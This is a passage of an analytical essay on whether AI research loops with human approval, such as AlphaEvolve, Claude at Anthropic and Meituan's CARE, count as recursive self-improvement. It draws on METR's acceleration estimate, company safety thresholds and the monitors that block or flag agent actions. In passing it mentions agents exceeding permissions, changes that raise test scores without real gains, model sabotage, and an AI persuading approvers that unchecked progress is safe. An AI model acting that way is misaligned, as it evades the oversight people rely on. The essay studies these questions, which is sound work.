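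The same measurements show part of what "people only supervise" means in practice. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen. According to IT之家, it examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system scans transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. The 50 or so most urgent of these, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

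Chen and colleagues would call this human-on-the-loop oversight. It has a different purpose from code review. The monitors look for dangerous actions, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. They would have no reason to stop a change that is harmless but badly written, or one that raises a model's test score without making the model more capable.

### Approving a model instead of a change

An engineer who approves a pull request accepts one change to a large codebase, which the team can usually revert if it turns out badly. Allowing a new model to work on AI research is a much larger decision, because that model will write and review many later proposals. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the engineer's approval belongs to R, while the choice of model changes P, the source of all the candidates. Engineers can approve every pull request in a model's training code without deciding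 that the finished model should help build its successor.

Anthropic made a decision of this second kind in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal "speed limits" to keep AI from improving itself entirely without people, and announced a voluntary experiment that he calls a "first small step". For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, a difference that Reuters pointed out, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

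The 14-day rule requires a wait of fixed length, unlike an approval step, where someone can refuse. The commitment includes no test that the model has to pass before it starts work. The delay gives people time to examine the model and perhaps find a reason to hold it back, but its value depends on what they do in those two weeks.

It is also narrow. It restricts only the newest model, so the previous one can still write code and run experiments. It covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", and much of the work described so far is hard to classify as that or something else. For example, a company could classify a faster training kernel as infrastructure, even if it uses the time saved to build a more capable model.

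Olle Häggström, a critic of the plan, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement would still need six more generations of Claude. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be smaller if older models kept the research going in the meantime. The rule therefore does little to slow the loop, but it shows that a company can treat the use of a model in AI research as a separate decision with its own rule, rather than an automatic step after training.

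### How much faster the research goes

Human direction and review may slow the work. The best outside evidence on its overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

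METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was about 1.7 before the data included Anthropic's recent unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

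The uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

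A faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as more staff or more computing power. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. The argument starts from a model in which researchers, human or AI, supply ideas and code, and computing power runs the experiments that test them:

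progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, a company has a strong incentive to double its computing power for experiments too, because untested ideas are worth little. Doubling both would double progress, while doubling labour alone would raise it by only about 46% (a factor of 2^0.55). Lorica notes that METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point is about the compute that researchers use for experiments.

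The two estimates differ partly in what they count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had produced more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with some of the results. Tadepalli's division is more useful for deciding how to slow the process, because it implies that limiting computing power for research would have a large effect even if AI kept writing the code.

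Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

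Whether AI makes progress slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating that research rather than growth in computing or other inputs. Neither condition involves human approval, so a company could cross the threshold even if an engineer read and approved every merge.

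In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

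If METR is right about the size of the speedup, human review evidently didn't prevent it, but it's harder to say whether review reduced it. Anthropic calls code review a bottleneck, while METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Both could be true, since a slow step can slow a process down without stopping it from getting faster, particularly if automated reviewers take over more of the reading. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

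## The case that approval makes it assisted engineering

If research at Anthropic is going about twice as fast while engineers still review code, the engineers may simply have very good tools. On this view, people improve the AI with help from Claude or AlphaEvolve. Its defenders make three independent arguments, which concern what "recursive self-improvement" means, who selects the changes, and whether these loops contain any single thing that could improve itself.

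### A term reserved for full autonomy

In its June essay, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, described it more plainly in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as someone telling an AI system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so "completely autonomously". Clark thinks it more likely than not that this will be possible by the end of 2028.

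The essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development work and the gains compound, but people still set research directions and judge results. Only in the third do AI systems build their own successors, and this is the only one Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the second.

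*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea in more detail for robotics. It distinguishes a robot's ability to do tasks alone from improvement autonomy, the ability to get better without people driving the process. A robot may sort parcels unaided and still lack improvement autonomy, because people collect its training data, diagnose its failures and make the final choice of which update to adopt. To count as improving itself, a system must produce a lasting change with its own procedure, keep it based on evidence from its own experience, and then score higher on tests it can't alter. No person may modify its models, its other software or the procedure that improves them. Systems whose lasting changes depend on human intervention are rated L0, the lowest of six levels. A system would presumably be rated L0 if an engineer decided which changes to keep,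 even if she never edited its code.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) applied this definition to a simulated robot arm. A language model controlled the arm using written rules and facts, and only those could change. A language model also proposed the rewrites, and software kept one only if the arm then passed at least three more validation trials and was no less safe. Depending on the run, the arm passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unseen trials with the rewritten rules and facts than with the originals. Yang and Xu count that as self-improvement. They also changed the improvement procedure themselves between runs, but they call those changes "design work, not self-improvement".

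The human contribution was large. Yang and Xu wrote three versions of the procedure and set the threshold for keeping a rewrite. When the system began to revise its own method of proposing changes, it filled the method with instructions specific to this arm. A revision passed only after Yang and Xu added a rule against that. The definition allows this work because it happened between runs. If one of them had clicked "accept" on every rewrite that met the threshold, the arm would have ended up with the same instructions and scores, but the system would presumably have dropped to L0.

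That is a serious objection to settling the matter by definition, because a signature that is always given would reclassify a process in which nothing else had changed. A defender can answer that the definition tracks control, not results. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has some control over the car even in a lesson where she never touches the pedal. This is a good answer, but it relies less on the signature than on the approver's ability and willingness to refuse, which the definition doesn't mention.

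Anthropic thinks today's Claude falls short of a self-improving system because of its weaker judgement about which goals to pursue, not because people approve its changes. In an experiment the company published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves. By Anthropic's account, people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction, yet the company still says it hasn't reached recursive self-improvement. If it does reach that point, it expects people to concentrate on "oversight,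 validation, and verification", which could well include refusing changes.

Others use the term more broadly. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it "very inclusively", even where people do almost all the work, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes the process as already emerging inside AI companies. Ord and Anthropic could disagree about what to call a training run even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

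Grading autonomy on a scale avoids some of this trouble. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, grades AI autonomy in research from L1 to L5. At L3, people approve consequential decisions, and at L4 the AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people set. The report rates experimentation and deployment at L4 but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at L2. One project can therefore be assisted engineering in some parts and close to unassisted in others.

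### Who selects the changes

The argument from selection is that whoever adopts a proposed change directs the improvement, because the change does nothing until someone adopts it. Plant breeding shows how much selection alone can do. Early farmers didn't design the mutations that turned wild grasses into wheat and maize, and couldn't have predicted them, but they chose which plants to sow from, and people credit them with the improvement. By the same reasoning, an engineer who picks among an AI's proposals would deserve the same credit, even for a compute kernel she could never have written.

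Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, thinks today's models depend on people to choose which part of the code to improve and to check the result (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). An AI that can't tell whether its own work is good may stall after the first round. If that is right, the people who check results keep the loop going as well as guard against bad changes. Schlak adds that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line, which is hard to believe given how much of it they now merge.

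But a breeder chooses from a whole field, and the chosen plants become the parents of the next generation. The engineer at the imaginary kernel company saw only one of 500 candidates, and software picks the parents in AlphaEvolve too. Refusing a pull request steers later proposals only if someone feeds the refusal back to the AI.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. Picking one candidate out of 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A yes-or-no decision supplies at most 1 bit, and less when the answer is predictable. If an approver accepts a share p of the proposals, each decision supplies on average this many bits:

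H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

That comes to 1 bit if she accepts half of them and only 0.14 if she accepts 98%. Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much it matters, and a single refusal could block a disastrous change. Still, the script at the kernel company did most of the selecting.

A defender can point out that people directed the search, because an engineer wrote the script and the head of training set the goal. This is true, and it describes Google's AlphaEvolve projects well, but it makes the approval step less important. If people direct the improvement through the goal and the evaluator, they would still direct it after the company turned on automatic merging, so a loop with no approval would also be assisted engineering. To show that approval makes the difference, a defender needs evidence that approvers refuse changes the evaluator has passed,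 or would refuse bad ones.

### The missing self

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The question is hard to answer for the tiling rule from AlphaEvolve. One Gemini model proposed the rule, other software scored and ranked it, and a later Gemini model with different weights benefited from it. The model that proposed the rule did not change. Engineers connected these parts, and on this argument "self-improvement" is a name for the engineers' work.

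Salvaggio focuses on where the loop gets its signal. An automated test replaces human judgement for one particular task, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that current models can't do this equally well at every layer of their own design. Many copies of one model in a closed loop tend to converge on the same tasks. The evidence comes from a study in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

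Doubts about whether such systems really improve themselves are older than current coding agents. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program that used GPT-4 to generate several better versions of a piece of code and returned the best. Then they ran the program on itself. The result was better than the original at improving other code, but they wrote that this was "not full recursive self-improvement", because GPT-4 hadn't changed. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noted that if a system replaced most of its code in each generation, there would be little left for "self" to refer to. Yampolskiy also used the term "indirect" recursive improvement for scientists building better AI with steadily better software. In Yampolskiy's view, the team as a whole isn't improving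 itself, because the scientists don't get any better.

One reply is that "self" was never meant so literally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word "in a purely structural way", for a process that acts on itself, and suggests that "auto-improvement" would work equally well. People also say that a company reformed itself when one department drafted the reform and another adopted it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues count a training server outside a robot as part of the system if the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes into what the robot keeps.

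The reply works, but only if the system is taken to be Google as a whole, including its engineers. That system does improve itself, but it is a company, and companies have always improved their own tools. If the system is only the software, the engineers who connect the parts are outside help.

Wherever the boundary goes, the model, the evaluator and the kernel would remain just as separate if the company replaced the approving engineer with automatic merging. The missing self is therefore a reason to doubt the term "self-improvement" for unattended loops as well. Salvaggio's practical point about signals holds up better. In the cell-prediction campaign, it took a person to notice that the metric was stuck at zero, but that person didn't need the power to approve changes.

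### Compilers and chip-design software

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes sceptics with a simpler complaint. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said the growing amount of AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", which addresses their motives more than the evidence.

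Giansiracusa is right about the code. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody infers that compilers are improving themselves. But Giansiracusa commented in June, before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had also anticipated a stronger version of the complaint, that choosing what to work on matters most and Claude is only a capable assistant if it can't do that. It answered that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that gains would compound even if Claude never learned to choose well, because each researcher would steer far more work. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but Claude would still be an assistant because researchers would be choosing the work.

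Some compilers compile themselves. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) traces the practice to a Lisp compiler that Hart and Levin built at MIT in 1962. An optimising compiler, which makes programs faster as it translates them, can speed itself up. Yampolskiy suggests it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon nothing, for a total of about 24%.

Programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, let alone approve each optimisation. If human approval were what separated a tool from a self-improving system, a compiler that compiles itself would be easier to call self-improving than AlphaEvolve at Google. A better reason to call the compiler a tool is that it isn't inventive. It applies a fixed list of techniques that programmers gave it, and running faster doesn't add to that list.

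*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a precise check for this, called a swap test. An evaluator gives the earlier and later versions of an improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. An ordinary compiler and its recompiled copy would turn the same source code into the same machine code, though the copy would finish sooner. The test doesn't require knowing who approved what. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared earlier and later versions this way.

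A language model can also reproduce itself without improving. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, a coding agent writes an equivalent agent from a specification, and the new agent then does the same. But language models can also come up with methods that nobody gave them. When Zelikman and colleagues ran their program on itself, GPT-4 proposed genetic algorithms and several other search strategies. The compiler comparison therefore can't show that AI systems are mere tools, because it holds only if they can't come up with new methods, and to some extent they can.

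Chip-design software is a closer match to AlphaEvolve, but a harder case to interpret. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Google's AlphaChip helped design four generations of TPUs. When this work made the news, Mind Matters' *Can AI Design AI?* (2021) objected that "anything can be intelligence if we set the bar low enough". AlphaChip worked on a narrow part of chip design, and engineers decided what to build. Either fact could explain why few people called it self-improving.

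Later events favour narrowness as the explanation. AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to apply AI to the whole design process, and they now talk of recursive self-improvement. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* describes their aim as an endless loop in which AI designs better chips and the chips train smarter AI. The software's scope has grown, but nobody has announced that engineers will stop approving the chips. The founders had raised $335 million by January 2026, so they have a commercial reason to prefer the grander term. But researchers with less at stake use it in the same way. The full title of *CARE*, the customer-service system with deployment gates, includes "recursive self-improvement".

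### If approvers accepted everything

If a company's records showed that its engineers had accepted every AI proposal for a year, the argument from definition would still hold, because a person took part. But the definition would then rest on a formality. The argument that the self is missing would be unaffected. The argument from selection would be weakened most, because its defenders would have to concede that the approvers had filtered nothing out and that any direction people gave came from the goal and the evaluator.

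People who call the process assisted engineering could still say that the approvers would have refused a bad change but never received one. A record of approving every change is consistent with that, and equally consistent with approvers who would have signed anything. The company could find out which is true by submitting a change it knows to be bad without telling the approvers.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a process in which people approve the steps and the AI does everything else. He warns that the approvers may at some point stop understanding what is going on, but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, engineers would find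 it even harder to overrule a system more capable than they are. This analogy is not direct evidence about engineers, who can check the AI's arguments with tests that a judge may lack. If engineers did defer in this way, they would remain accountable for the changes they signed, which could matter to a regulator or a court, but the assisted-engineering view could no longer claim that their approval directs the improvement.

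## The case that the loop improves itself despite approval

People who take the opposing view argue that if each round of changes makes the next round more productive, the process is improving itself, even when an engineer approves the changes. Some add that people in the loop only slow the process down.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

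Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include human approval, but an approval step could be added. If a machine designed a better successor, people could prevent the explosion by refusing to build the successor. If they agreed to build it, the explosion would go ahead, and Good's reasoning gives no grounds for describing the process differently just because they could have stopped it.

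Neither AlphaEvolve nor Claude surpasses every person at everything, as the definition requires, so the 1965 argument doesn't apply to them directly. Good's earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires less. It says that a machine that is good enough "can be put to work designing an even better machine". Somebody has to put it to work, which is roughly what an engineer does when she gives AlphaEvolve a kernel.

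Defenders of the full-autonomy definition can quote Good too. In the 1959 passage, people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the 1965 paper predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. Good was describing a process that starts with people in it and ends without them, but these passages leave open when that process becomes recursive.

### Feedback as the definition

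In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki write that recursive improvement can be the shared work of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, not just one AI rewriting itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. They reserve the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case where AI systems do much of the work of producing, evaluating and implementing the improvements with limited human direction.

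Under this definition, whether the imaginary kernel company's loop is recursive doesn't depend on whether a person approves the changes. Suppose an engineer approves every kernel and the company uses the saved day for extra training. If that training enables the next model to find one faster kernel in every 200 candidates, where the old model found one in 500, the loop is recursive. The loop would not be recursive if software merged every faster kernel without human approval but the company left its chips idle on the saved day.

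The definition may be harder for real loops to meet than this example suggests. AI has to make AI research more productive, and that research has to yield an AI that is better at research. The Sienickis point out that neither step is automatic. A model can improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is holding the research up, and a good idea may still have to wait for scarce computing power. They treat AlphaEvolve only as evidence of useful assistance, partly because such systems rely on objectives and evaluation setups supplied from outside. They also don't think a growing share of AI-written code would demonstrate recursion.

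### The laboratory as the thing that improves

The feedback definition also suggests an answer to the complaint that these loops contain no self. The capacity to do AI research belongs to a whole laboratory, including its engineers, models, evaluators, chips and accumulated code, rather than to Claude or Gemini alone. When the laboratory builds a better model and uses it, the laboratory becomes more productive. An engineer who approves a change works inside that system, so her approval is one of the steps by which the laboratory changes itself. Similarly, a country that amends its constitution by referendum is changing its own constitution, even though its voters can reject any amendment.

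Douglas Engelbart described a version of this idea in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as a single system. His research plan included "regeneration", in which researchers would use the tools they had built to help build better ones.

Salvaggio compares a recursive system that nobody can redirect to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into noise. This criticism of closed loops fits the view that the unit improving itself is the whole laboratory, including its people. If models do need people to redirect them, a laboratory with people in it is a better candidate for sustained self-improvement than a model left alone.

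The problem with saying that the loop improves itself is that companies have always improved their own tools. Toolmakers, for instance, have long used lathes to make better lathes. A defender of the view can consistently reply that those companies have feedback loops too, only weaker ones, but this gives up the claim that AI laboratories are doing something new in kind.

J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* suggests a narrower test, although Licklider wrote it for another purpose. In Licklider's account, the operator of an older machine supplied the initiative, direction, integration and criterion, and the machine only extended the operator's arm or eye. Licklider contrasted this with a partnership like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food.

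A lathe supplies none of the four. AlphaEvolve supplies some of the direction, because it chooses which programs to build on, but engineers pick the problem and write the evaluator. Claude supplies more when it designs its own experiments, or when it reviews code, because it then applies its own criterion. The objection about good tools is therefore fairly strong for AlphaEvolve and weaker for a laboratory where AI leads about a quarter of the research. Approval is only part of what Licklider meant by the criterion. At the kernel company, the engineer who wrote the 200 test cases supplied much of the criterion, though a colleague gave the approval.

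### A customer-service agent that trains on its own mistakes

Some researchers already use the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops with an approver. The clearest example is *CARE*, the customer-service system that the delivery company Meituan runs for food orders in seven regions. Its developers wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which was expensive, with a smaller model of their own that would keep learning. They call this process recursive self-improvement, but also class it as bounded, in Chen and colleagues' sense.

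The small model handles part of the live traffic, and an outside frontier model checks its conversations for failures. When a conversation fails, the system determines whether the small model or another component was at fault. If it was the small model, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, such as refunding an order without checking whether it had arrived, and writes a repair. A second copy of the small model, acting as teacher, receives the diagnosis and the repair. The student copy receives neither, and training moves its answer towards the teacher's.

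To be released, the new version must then score at least as well as the deployed version on a combined test, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval.

Over five rounds, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above. The share of simulated cases the model completed correctly rose much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%. The developers call the system self-improving "in the source of its experience and of its teacher", but they list the outside model, the staff who repair other components and the person who approves each release as outside help.

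It is doubtful whether *CARE* meets the Sienickis' definition. A better model may make a better teacher, but the outside model still finds the failures and writes the repairs, and it doesn't improve when the small model does. The developers also chose the training method, and that choice mattered a lot. They tried two standard alternatives on a small set of repairs. One collapsed during training, and the other produced an agent that passed only 15.1% of simulated cases because it kept handing customers over immediately.

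Success may even slow the loop down, because the model learns from its failures. If live conversations follow the test results, 1,000 of them now yield about 20 failures, down from 64. *CARE* shows that researchers are willing to call a loop with human approval self-improving, but it is weak evidence that such a loop builds its own capacity to improve.

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, some early readers concluded that Gemini was already improving itself in a meaningful sense. The tiling rule does create feedback, but very little. Suppose Google used the whole 1% saving from the rule to improve Gemini, and Gemini became 1% better at finding savings as a result. A search that would have found another 1% saving would then find 1.01%. Some of AlphaEvolve's results had also been in use for a year before the announcement, so any effect on the pace of AI progress was already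 part of the trend that people were extrapolating.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for extra precautions, and several of these thresholds concern AI research itself. They are a useful check on the argument over whether a loop that needs human approval counts as improving itself, because a company that thought approval made the difference could have written it into the threshold.

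The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in either of two ways. One, based on autonomy, requires models that could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This requirement depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could meet it while still employing every researcher and having them approve every change.

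The other route is acceleration, the one that METR's estimate of doubled progress bears on. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, so a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. (It isn't 18, because the second year's gain builds on the first.)

The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration", a condition close to the Sienickis' definition. A single jump in speed would not be enough without the prospect of further gains from it.

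Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's change log that since April the wording has made clear that it refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference can be large. In Tadepalli's model, where labour counts for a little over half, labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress.

Anthropic lists code review among the precautions it recommends for the whole industry once AI reaches this level, as a way to limit a model's opportunities for sabotage. It therefore treats review as part of the response to automated research. It doesn't cite review anywhere in the threshold as a reason to think that the research isn't automated.

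Having two routes matters because acceleration can arrive well before full autonomy. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had overlooked this possibility. But the acceleration route depends on a number nobody can measure precisely. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private August report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and a laboratory at 1.97 does not differ in any important way from one at 2.

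The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Under this definition, the researchers are still working, and the model needs neither autonomy nor a measured speedup to qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. If a day of an agent's work were as good as a mid-career engineer's, that would be well past the High level. But OpenAI describes its system as a research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, so the count of days can't show whether it has reached High.

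OpenAI identifies the upper level, Critical, with recursive self-improvement. A model can reach it by being a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. Like Anthropic's threshold, Critical can be reached through either autonomy or acceleration. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and for Critical it must also have them during development.

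A company that kept human approval could reach Critical on speed alone. Approval would make this harder, since OpenAI's example is a new model generation in four weeks, and a two-week wait like the one Anthropic has announced would take half of that time. But a company with quick approvers, or one that prepared the next model during the wait, could still reach it.

The other indicator is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI alone judges whether the indicator has been met. In the published safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The framework is still in use, and in a 2026 announcement OpenAI said that it could not rule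 out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. This suggests that it may act on a threshold without being certain that a model has crossed it.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework splits the two conditions, autonomy and acceleration, into separate levels. A model reaches the autonomy level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress. AlphaEvolve could reach the acceleration level even if its users approved every result, although a 1% saving in training time is nowhere near enough.

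None of the three companies makes an exception for approved changes. This is good evidence that they don't expect approval to remove the danger, but weaker evidence that the process should be called self-improvement. A company can worry about very fast progress whether the cause is self-improvement or well-equipped engineers. Anthropic sets a threshold that it could cross through acceleration alone, yet it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full autonomy. OpenAI gives more support to the view that the loop improves itself despite approval, because it accepts speed as a sign of recursive self-improvement.

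### Recursion and ordinary progress

Better microscopes helped people make better lenses, and better computers helped them design better computers. Nearly all technical progress feeds back into itself to some degree, so a definition by feedback has to say how much is enough. One way to put the question is to compare the gain from one round with the gain from the next, while the number of people and the amount of computing power stay the same:

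gₙ₊₁ = r × gₙ

Suppose the first round makes an AI system 10 points better on some scale. If r is 0.5, later rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If r is 1, every round adds 10. If r is 1.2, the rounds add 10, 12 and 14.4, and the gains keep growing. Improvements in one round help the next in all three cases, so all three could count as recursive, but only the last resembles Good's explosion. The Sienickis concede that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

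Forecasts depend heavily on the value of r. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. If progress has instead doubled in speed and will stay at the new pace, that conclusion doesn't follow. A single measurement of the speed can't show which is happening.

AI laboratories have also been adding people and computing power, which could speed up progress without any feedback from AI. In his report, Engelbart used a crude but sensible method to isolate the effect of a tool. He tied a brick to a pencil to "de-augment" the writer, and compared the results. A laboratory could do something similar by giving some teams last year's models for a few months, with the same computing power and comparable staff. If those teams made much less progress, the newer models would be responsible for the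 difference.

That would establish only half of the loop. The laboratory would also have to show that the extra progress led to a model that speeds up research more than the current one does, which could take another generation of models or longer. If r is small, "ordinary technical progress with a very good tool" would be a fair description, whoever approved the changes.

It is also unclear where the larger unit ends. If the self includes the laboratory because its engineers and evaluators contribute to the loop, it could also include the laboratory's chip supplier, the electricity companies and the universities that trained its staff. Each addition makes the claim of self-improvement easier to defend but less informative about AI. A defender could draw the boundary at the company because its managers decide what goes into the next model, but that defines the self by who is in control, and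 the two sides disagree about who is in control.

The larger-unit argument also treats all approval alike. Two laboratories might have models that speed up their research by the same amount. In one, engineers refuse half of what the AI proposes and could halt the work tomorrow. In the other, they approve everything and no longer understand the code. On this view, both laboratories improve themselves, and approval is an internal step in each. But someone deciding whether to let either laboratory continue would need to know which kind of approval it had.

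## How much the approver decides

On an intermediate view, human approval matters in proportion to what it changes, so a laboratory that refuses half of the proposals is closer to assisted engineering than one that approves them all. This view sets no threshold at which engineering becomes self-improvement, but people can test it, at least roughly, against records that most software teams already keep.

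The easiest way to measure how much the approver decides is the acceptance rate. A more informative way is to compare the system with what it would have become if every proposal had passed. A company could do this by keeping a second copy of its system, merging every proposal into the copy automatically, and letting the copy generate its own later proposals. If the two systems still performed alike after several rounds, approval had changed little.

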